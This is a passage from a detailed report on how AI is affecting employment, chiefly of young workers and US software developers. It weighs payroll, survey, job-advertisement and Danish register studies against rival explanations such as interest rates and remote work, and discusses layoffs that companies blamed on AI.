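The first term accounts for lasting differences in staffing within a firm, such as a bank employing more accountants than cleaners. The second accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as higher borrowing costs. γ is the remaining change in each exposed fifth relative to the least exposed one since November 2022. If a firm cuts its young staff by 10 percent in every fifth, γ stays at zero. If it cuts the least exposed fifth from 50 to 45 and the most exposed from 100 to 80, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, so the estimated relative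 decline is 11 percent.

This comparison is stricter than the 19 percent, but its results proved sensitive to changes in the data and in which firms were included. For the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. When they reran the regression under the strict rules of the August 2025 version, which kept only firms with enough young workers in every fifth, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (a log point is close to 1 percent at this size) and was no longer statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed fifth was 12.8 log points, compared with 10.5 before. Under looser rules that admit more firms, the estimates are 6.8 and 11.3 log points, and both are significant.

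Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the 19 percent shortfall because it requires no modelling choices, but it also controls for nothing. It isn't comparable with their earlier headline figures of 13 and 16 percent, which were measured differently. By the new measure, the shortfall was 15 percent with data to July 2025 and is 19 percent now. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, they accept that the sensitivity of the within-firm estimates raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. The within-firm figures, roughly 7 and 11 percent, are probably the better guide to how differently one employer treats beginners in exposed and unexposed jobs.

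### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the Federal Reserve caused the decline in entry-level jobs by raising interest rates. Rates rose by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet studied 238 million US job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply.

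They also doubt that firms could have adopted AI fast enough to cause the decline. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not offer companies a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees until that August, and in late 2023 fewer than 10 percent of large US firms planned to use AI in production within six months.

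A hiring freeze alone can make employers appear to be targeting young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers stop hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 22-to-25 band loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The 26-to-30 band stays the same size, because the people who turn 26 replace those who turn 31.

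A hiring freeze in every occupation would shrink the youngest age band in all of them, so a gap between occupations needs a further explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that hiring slowed most in exposed occupations, where 38 percent of workers are in information, finance and professional services, sectors sensitive to the cost of credit. Differences in the age at which people enter an occupation could also produce a gap. Many people start in shops or warehouses at 19 and are already employed there when they reach the 22-to-25 band, while most programmers are hired after college, so an equal freeze would reduce the number of young programmers more.

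Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations such as construction respond strongly and have little exposure to AI. When they compared occupations with similar interest-rate sensitivity, the gap for young workers was 17.8 points, down from 17.9. This test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, mainly capture effects on goods industries and do not distinguish workers by age. They also found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, where entry at 22 is less common.

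Timing is a better argument against the interest-rate explanation. Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, yet the gap kept widening through mid-2026. But timing also weakens part of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' original account. Their February 2026 reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reports that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 after controlling for firm-wide changes, and that the earlier decline was probably due at least partly to other factors. So the interest-rate explanation is fairly convincing for 2022 and 2023 and much less so for the years since.

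### Remote work

Most jobs that people can do from home are done on a computer, and AI can do much of that work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two occupations suited to remote work among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have therefore mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work are each associated with a fall in the junior share of new hires. When both were included in the same regression, the link with AI disappeared.

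Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on the ADP records, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and got the opposite result. Between 2019 and 2025, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.06 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Controlling for remote work raised this figure to 1.52 points, and remote work was no longer associated with a decline.

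Lambert and Schindler define juniors by the seniority of the role and use online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by the worker's age and use payroll records. Until somebody applies both definitions to both sources, the disagreement will remain unresolved, and the payroll evidence that AI matters more should carry limited weight.

The two explanations may also be compatible. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, notes that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, before ChatGPT. He argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate written tasks, which machines could later take over. If he is right, remote work would explain the early decline and AI some of the later one.

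### Education and older trends

Controlling for the share of college graduates in an occupation weakens the result more than any other control. The table gives the gap in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths, for workers aged 22 to 25. The first column uses firms with records since 2018, and the second uses firms with records since 2021.

| Compared among occupations with similar | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
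|---|---|---|
| (no control) | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Suitability for remote work | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Remote work in job advertisements | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (weakly significant) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| Interest rates, graduates and advertised remote work | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

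How to interpret the drop depends on what the share of graduates measures. If graduate jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to students' learning, the smaller figures are right and AI did not cause most of the gap. If AI mainly replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two sets of figures as the ends of a range, from about 9 to about 18 points in the longer sample.

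Among occupations in which more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell overall, and that the trend differed only slightly between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Young developers have done badly compared with young plumbers, but much less clearly so compared with other young graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also traced the same gap back in time, using the firms with records since 2018. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They argue that the first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, and that a simple return to normal would have stopped there. The other 17 points were lost afterwards.

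That means the pandemic's after-effects can't explain the whole decline. It does not show that something new began in November 2022, because a slow change that started in 2020 could have pushed the line below its old level and kept it falling. Frank and colleagues' finding that exposed jobs were already deteriorating in early 2022 fits this reading. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that, whatever the cause, "it's not going away". The records support that claim more firmly than they support any particular cause.

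### The weaker pattern in household surveys

The sample of ADP clients has a higher share of large firms and manufacturers than American employers as a whole, and a lower share of shops and restaurants. It deliberately excludes companies founded since 2021, so a programmer who joins one of them is not counted there. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent, about twice as fast as national payrolls.

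Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP payroll records with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In the ADP records, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the difference was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Counting only full-time employees, as ADP's sample does, barely changed the survey result. The Census Bureau's 2024 revision of its population weights may explain part of the discrepancy, since the difference in the unweighted survey responses is 4.7 points.

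How much the ADP records and the survey disagree depends on the industry. In professional services, information and finance, where many developers work, the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP records and 21.3 points in the survey. In education, health and public administration, young workers in exposed occupations fell slightly behind in the ADP records but pulled well ahead in the survey. The national figure of 19 percent is therefore probably too high, but the decline in the industries that employ most programmers looks real.

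Neither source can confirm the figure for young developers alone. The monthly Current Population Survey interviews between 23 and 48 developers aged 22 to 25, and its estimates for groups this small often jump by 20 percent from one month to the next. Outsiders can download only ADP's totals by occupation. ADP also supports the Stanford lab financially.

### Government records, résumés and Britain

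Three other studies have looked for the same pattern in different data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that classify workers by age, state and industry. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell in the more exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but that some of these trends may have started earlier. Tucker also found that interest-rate exposure explains little of the divergence. The records aren't limited to one payroll company's clients, which addresses part of the concern about ADP's data. But measuring exposure by industry is imprecise, because a hospital's programmers and nurses get the same score.

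*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) used US résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, junior employment fell sharply at the adopters, most of all in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment hardly changed. In those occupations, employers were also removing tasks that AI can do from advertisements for junior posts, which interest rates do not easily explain. The adopters may differ from other firms in ways besides AI, including how much of their work they do remotely.

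Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) also found declines in AI-exposed entry-level employment in the United Kingdom. The American tax change on software costs cannot explain a British decline. Remote work could explain it, since it spread in both countries, and Lambert and Schindler's data include Britain.

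## US coders as a whole, and the layoffs blamed on AI

Employers can hire fewer 22-year-olds and still employ more software developers than ever, so the payroll records don't show whether AI has reduced work for the occupation as a whole. The main estimate for the United States comes from two Federal Reserve Board economists, Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*. They found that the number of coders is still rising, but since ChatGPT appeared it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before, even after accounting for how the industries that employ them have fared.

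Crane and Soto define coders by skill rather than job title. O\*NET rates the importance of computer programming to most jobs on a scale from 1 to 5, and they include every occupation that scores above 2.76. Programmers score 4.75. The group also includes network and database administrators, people who program computer-controlled machine tools, and some physicists and mathematicians. It made up about 3.7 percent of US jobs in 2022, or roughly 5.7 million.

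Many occupations score close to the cut-off. Computer scientists and web developers, at 2.78, are just inside it, and the managers of computer departments, at 2.75, are just outside. O\*NET has no programming score for software developers, the largest occupation in the group. Crane and Soto estimated one from its list of developers' tasks, but the result was low because the list is mostly about designing software and meeting clients. They included developers anyway, after checking how people in the job describe their duties.

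### The missing growth

Crane and Soto took monthly employment from the Current Population Survey and fitted a trend line whose slope could change in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out:

log(coders) = α + β₁ × after + β₂ × time + β₃ × after × time

Here "after" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, β₂ is the growth rate before ChatGPT, and β₃ is the change in that rate. Coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterwards, a drop of 3.9 percentage points.

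Much of this could have happened without AI. Software companies boomed during the pandemic and stalled in 2022, and their coders would have stalled with them. Crane and Soto therefore worked out how coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff:

expected growth = sum over industries of (share of all coders who work there) × (growth in that industry's other jobs)

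Suppose 60 percent of coders work in software firms, where the number of other staff grew by 1 percent, and 40 percent work in banks, where it grew by 4 percent. Expected growth in the number of coders is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 percent. If the number actually grew by 0.5 percent, the 1.7-point shortfall reflects something that affected coders but not their colleagues. Crane and Soto added up the monthly figures for expected growth into a counterfactual and reran the trend regression on the gap between it and actual employment.

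| | Coder growth before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT | Change after allowing for industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% a year | −3.9 points | −3.2 points |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% a year | −6.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Other industries | 3.9% a year | −2.0 points | −3.0 points |

Weak business explains a good part of the slowdown in coding jobs in the industries with the most coders, but none of it elsewhere, where other jobs grew faster than before and coding jobs did not keep up. The slowdown that remains after adjusting for business conditions is similar in both groups, which is the best argument that something happened to the occupation itself.

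Over three years, a shortfall of 3 percent a year on a base of 5.7 million comes to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the missing coders will have found work in other occupations, and some may be in jobs, such as management, that now use more of their coding skills. They also roughly estimated 475,000 missing jobs from an early version of the payroll study. The similarity between the two estimates means little, because the first counts coders of every age and the second counts people aged 22 to 25 in every exposed occupation.

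### How much the estimate can bear

The timing fits AI only loosely. On Crane and Soto's charts, the gap between coders and the counterfactual widens mainly from the middle of 2024, which is plausible if employers waited to see what the tools could do. But a formal test for a change in trend puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto think the test confused the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI, though June 2022 is also close to when Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI began to deteriorate. Before November 2022, coders were already falling behind the counterfactual by about 1 point a year, so part of the present gap continues an older trend.

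The result also depends on how coders are defined. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25 percent larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. They expected this, since they had chosen a group large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect. It may still be a concern, because the stricter definition differs from the main one by a single large occupation. Other checks gave the result more support. Leaving out software developers barely changed it, and the fifth of jobs with the least AI use had no comparable slowdown in most versions of the test.

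The method also assumes that a bad year for an industry shrinks every occupation in it by the same proportion, which is doubtful for software. A company short of money may stop building new products but keep its sales and support staff, so the effect of high interest rates would look like a shock specific to coders. The 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive could have the same effect. Crane and Soto respond that the slowdown also appears in industries where few people write code and the tax change should matter less. They found no break in coders' wages in 2022, though a shift towards older and better-paid staff could hide one.

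The method's counterfactual can also be wrong because a technology may change how many people the whole industry employs. Crane and Soto applied the method to US bank tellers, whose employment stayed flat from about 1980 while cash machines took over much of their work. The method correctly shows a large shock to tellers, whose numbers would have multiplied if they had kept their share of bank jobs. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them, so the method counts some teller jobs as lost that would not have existed without the machines. Likewise, the coders' counterfactual is too high if AI is helping software firms to expand, and too low if AI is replacing those firms' other staff.

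Even taken at face value, the shortfall is small nationally. Coders hold 3.7 percent of jobs, so if coder employment grows 3 points a year more slowly, total employment growth falls by about 0.1 points a year, and only if none of the missing coders works elsewhere. Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, treat software engineering as a channel through which AI affects the whole economy and set out to measure its size. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged that the effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". They reached the same view of AI's effect on national productivity, and noted that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

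### Job advertisements

Data on job openings are more recent than employment counts. Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed showing that US openings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had recently begun to rise slightly. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a blog post that compiles public data, notes that openings peaked before ChatGPT existed. Capable coding agents arrived after the steepest part of the fall, so they can't have caused it.

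Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen by 15 percent, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery. A month later, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled. Its data on openings come from a tracker of more than 9,000 technology companies around the world, whereas Indeed carries advertisements from US employers of every kind. Both reports can be right if most of the new listings are outside the technology industry, which would match Crane and Soto's finding that coder employment has been flat in coding-heavy industries and has grown in others.

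Rachitsky also found that demand for product managers was rising and demand for designers was at a record low. Product managers decide what a software team should build, so the rising demand for them is relevant to the argument, discussed below, that making such decisions will keep engineers employed.

### Why faster coding saves so little labour

A shortfall of 3 points a year looks modest given how quickly and cheaply AI writes code. One possible reason is that firms have not yet saved much labour. The best evidence on this comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events, such as code submissions, task assignments and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

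Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet done so. They argue that early and late adopters would have followed the same path without the tools, because adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

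They distinguish assistants, which suggest code as the engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, from agents, which carry out longer tasks partly on their own. Assistants raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 9 percent but had no other statistically significant effect on the amount of code. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests (larger bundles of changes submitted for review) by 23 percent.

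Finished work did not rise to match. Chen and Stratton counted resolved tasks and completed projects in the firms' planning software and found small increases that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They can rule out that agents raised output by more than 12 percent. To check whether engineers were taking on bigger tasks, they used machine learning to predict how long each task should take, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

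The extra code piled up at review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. In a survey by the software company Harness, cited by the trade news site CIO Dive, more than four in five developers said that most of the time they saved on coding now goes into checking the AI's output.

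Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8 percent in its engineers. Crane and Soto's shortfall, which adds up to about 9 percent over three years, is within that range. Chen and Stratton's design would also miss anything that affects every firm equally, such as a general reluctance to hire engineers while managers wait to see what AI can do.

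Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where much of the world's programming takes place. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year could have been full of unrecorded AI users. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect, so they ran the same test on coding tools without AI and compared one of their results with an earlier field experiment.

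After developers adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), their output changed as follows.

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues find far larger gains in code than Chen and Stratton do. Chen and Stratton measure adoption by firms, where many engineers may hardly use the tool, while Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who use it, mostly in public projects. In both studies, most of the gain in code does not carry through to finished products.

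Demirer and colleagues express this loss as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI and human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can stand in for another. It is zero when production follows a fixed recipe, like one driver per bus, and high when the inputs are nearly interchangeable. For a single stage of production in which code and human effort have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

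output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If effort stays at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and unlimited code raises it no higher. This ceiling depends on the weights, and would be 1.59 if code counted for three-quarters. But there is always a ceiling, because people still have to do their part, and raising it takes either more people or tools that do some of the human part.

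This helps explain why employers have not dismissed large numbers of engineers, and it also makes coding statistics a poor guide to saved labour. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the output of engineers on OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. It treats its estimate of the effect as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

The economist James Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) reports that the US had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile lists 1.7 million jobs, so the two counts must define the occupation differently.) Bessen divides the country's inflation-adjusted software output by the number of developers and finds that output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003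 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster still, at about 9.3 percent a year, and he argues that firms therefore need more developers even though each program takes fewer of them.

Bessen's figures are compatible with the review bottleneck. An extra 2 points a year for three years adds up to about 6 percent, well within the 12 percent that Chen and Stratton cannot rule out. If employment has held up because customers keep buying more software, it should survive further productivity gains as long as they keep doing so, but if it has held up because people must check the code, it depends on AI continuing to need checking.

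### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that software engineers will stay employed. Their newsletter essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. They say AI has shrunk the execution layer, but that execution was never the main constraint. They cite a review of earlier studies, whose estimates of the share of time developers spend writing code range from 9 to 61 percent.

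Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding is slow because it requires understanding users, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. They accept that AI will take over more of these decisions. But once any firm can hand a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage over its competitors, so people move on to harder ones. Delivery needs people because somebody must test the product, maintain it and answer for failures. They argue that liability law and sector regulation already require this in many cases, and that societies can choose to keep people accountable even if it is no longer technically necessary.

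The evidence so far supports the argument. Data from open-source developers who logged their work with agents indicate that only 44 percent of the agents' code remained in the developers' saved changes. Changes made with little human supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes made by humans alone. The developers were volunteers, and Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these data alone, but the results agree with what Chen and Stratton found at review.

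The argument is weakest in its claim that better AI will change little because most of the compression has already happened. Agents can now often finish, unaided, programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they may also get better at reviewing code. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the outer layers resist AI for reasons other than its limited abilities, but one of their reasons for keeping people in the delivery layer is that today's AI is too unreliable to ship critical code without them. That reason weakens as reliability improves. Demirer and colleagues leave the question open, saying that the bottleneck could ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages. Their data, like Chen and Stratton's, end in the first half of 2026.

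The need for accountability also does little to determine how many engineers a company employs. Someone must answer for its payment system, but the law doesn't require a team of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. This is less reassuring than they intend, since one operator with a crane can do the lifting of a whole crew. And the people who decide what to build need not be engineers. In Rachitsky's data, the figures for product managers are rising while those for engineers are flat.

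In their Jellyfish post *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton answer "Maybe Not", and they are sceptical of the related claim that AI frees engineers for more creative work. They also describe some critics' fear that employers have merely raised their demands for code and made engineering something like warehouse work. Engineers in that position have kept their jobs but may have lost what they liked about them.

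The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long counted computer programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's specification, separately from software engineers, who also design the software. The number of programmers was falling for decades before AI coding tools arrived, while the number of software engineers grew. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly take this as evidence that the broader job survives, but that was little help to people who could only do the narrower one.

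### Whether demand for software will run out

Narayanan and Kapoor think customers will buy enough extra software to keep engineers employed, because almost all office work can use software and much of it has never been worth automating at the old price. They contrast this with farming, where employment collapsed under mechanisation partly because people can eat only so much. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, and if there is a limit to the demand for code, they write, "we are nowhere near it".

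Bessen is also optimistic about the near future but less sure about the longer term. He thinks employment could fall if customers stopped wanting new or better software, as they eventually stopped wanting more cloth, or if machines came to make software without human labour.

There are signs that demand is limited in one part of the software market. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. New apps have multiplied since the middle of 2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps get almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a fixed amount of attention and business software does not. That is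 reasonable, and Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that companies buy or build for internal use, where most of any further growth would have to come from.

Software may also grow without creating work for software engineers. A lawyer with a coding agent can build her own tool for sorting contracts without hiring a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor bet against this becoming common. The programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL also raised hopes that ordinary people would soon do their own programming, but the difficulty turned out to be judgement more than syntax. Those past failures are weaker evidence now that users can describe what they want in English, but the lawyer still has to notice when the tool is wrong.

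Labour economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of software jobs. CIO Dive reports that Indeed's research arm asked more than 120 of them which kind of job AI was most likely to reduce. About one in five named software development, more than named accounting or administrative assistance, while 13 expected AI to increase the number of software jobs.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

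Company announcements in 2026 made AI's effect on jobs look much larger than the employment data did. In February, Block, which owns Cash App and Square, announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed it to work with smaller teams. In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, named AI as the main reason and said AI wrote 65 percent of the company's new code.

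Narayanan and Kapoor looked at other possible reasons for layoffs that had been blamed on AI. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure, and a data scientist who left the company wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor was demanding cuts. About 150 of the lost jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many roles, whereas cuts driven by AI should fall on programmers across the company. Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the cuts to AI, but the chief executive denied the connection and said the company was removing layers of management.

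Money trouble is a good explanation of why Block and Snap cut staff when they did. It doesn't show how many people they would have cut without AI, because a company that has to save money may cut more deeply if it thinks AI can make up for the lost staff. A former employee's view of her own team is also weak evidence about the whole company. Still, chief executives have an obvious motive to blame AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than admitting to financial constraints. People in the industry call this "AI washing".

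New York State requires companies planning mass layoffs to file a notice under its WARN Act. Since March 2025, the form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation", followed by a menu on which the employer can specify AI. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first full year ticked the box. By late May 2026, only Nespresso, the coffee company, had done so. Its notice covered 46 workers, about 0.2 percent of the roughly 25,000 in New York's filings.

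An employer may well prefer not to tick the box. Telling investors that AI has made the company efficient can raise its share price, but telling the state that AI caused layoffs invites bad publicity and perhaps regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report, but know of no specific evidence of it. The notices also cover only mass layoffs, so a company that simply doesn't replace departing engineers never has to file one. The figure is therefore good evidence that few large layoffs in New York happened because AI was already doing the work, but it isn't evidence about hiring.

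AI can also lead a company to lay people off without taking over their work. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, both laid off workers after customers turned to chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor separate these cases from the replacement of engineers, and they are right to do so when predicting demand for engineers. The distinction matters little to the people laid off, since a machine now does what customers used to pay their employer for. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the layoffs at IBM and SAP, which sell AI, as a transfer of staff from older products to a faster-growing one.

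### Cuts made in anticipation

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world. In anticipation of AI, 21 percent said their organisations had made large staff cuts and another 39 percent said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that when he asks companies planning such layoffs, nine out of ten have no tested AI system ready to fill the jobs.

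The survey counts executives, not workers, so it cannot show how many jobs were cut this way. Executives may also claim to be preparing for AI for the same reason hiring managers do. But the tenfold difference is too large to ignore. Most of these cuts are not displacement in the strict sense, because AI may not yet be able to do the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the executives have been misled about what AI can do. Crane and Soto suggest that a sensible firm might act early because hiring and dismissing engineers are both expensive. If it expects to need fewer engineers in two years, it may stop recruiting now, even if AI has not yet saved it any work. Crane and Soto's estimate of the coder shortfall would include such decisions, and they say that slower growth in coder employment is evidence that firms expect productivity gains, not that they have achieved them.

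This would explain how coder employment can fall behind while Chen and Stratton find little extra output in firms that use the tools. It also makes part of the shortfall reversible. If employers have overestimated AI, they will have to hire people to do the work after all. The recent rise in US software listings may be an early sign of that, though it is less encouraging for beginners because senior and AI-related roles have led it.

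## Danish firms whose use of AI is known

If employers are cutting jobs because AI already does the work, firms that use AI should be hiring less than similar firms that don't. If they are cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, the two kinds of firm may be hiring at similar rates. Researchers in the United States can seldom make this comparison, because they usually know which occupations AI could affect but not which firms use it.

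Danish researchers can link AI use to employment records for a large part of the workforce. Statistics Denmark keeps a monthly register of every employee's pay, hours, occupation and employer. It can send surveys to every Dane's digital mailbox and match each reply to the person's record. It also surveys firms about their use of information technology, and has included comparable questions about AI since 2022. Researchers therefore don't have to guess from an exposure score who uses AI. The register covers only employees, so, like the US payroll records, it leaves out freelance illustrators.

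### Workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compared Danish workers who use AI chatbots with workers in the same occupations who do not, and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Their March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reaches the same conclusion. It covers 11 occupations that AI could plausibly affect early: software developers, IT support specialists, accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 completed each one.

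In the second survey, about 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and only 6 percent said their employer prohibited it. Among workers whose employers did not encourage use, provide a chatbot or offer training, 41 percent had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent did so daily. Among those whose employers did all three, 93 percent had used one for work and 28 percent did so daily.

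The average time saving was 3 percent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. About 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on tasks that did not exist before, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. About 35 percent of these new tasks involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and about a quarter involved building AI into the firm's existing work. Some software developers, for example, now tune coding assistants by giving them feedback and examples from their own projects. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work, mostly because their students used chatbots.

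Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to look for effects on pay. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT appeared, and the gap did not widen afterwards. The revised paper rules out average effects on earnings larger than 2 percent, compared with 1 percent in the 2025 version. Even people who used chatbots daily, or saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain or loss. Software developers reported some of the largest time savings, and most negotiate their own pay, yet the estimated effect on their earnings was also close to zero. But the margin of error for any one occupation is much wider than 2 percent.

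Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and clerical work. Those who had changed had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them into jobs that used to require more expertise. But people often change occupation for better pay, and newcomers may use chatbots more because they are still learning, so the higher earnings growth is weak evidence of a benefit from AI.

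The paper also compares workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't. As in the United States, young workers' share of employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development. The drop was about 0.6 percentage points, from a base of about 8 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out that encouraging chatbots lowered the share by more than a third of a percentage point at the workplaces that did so. These made up about 43 percent of the total, so encouragement can explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, roughly a quarter of the fall.

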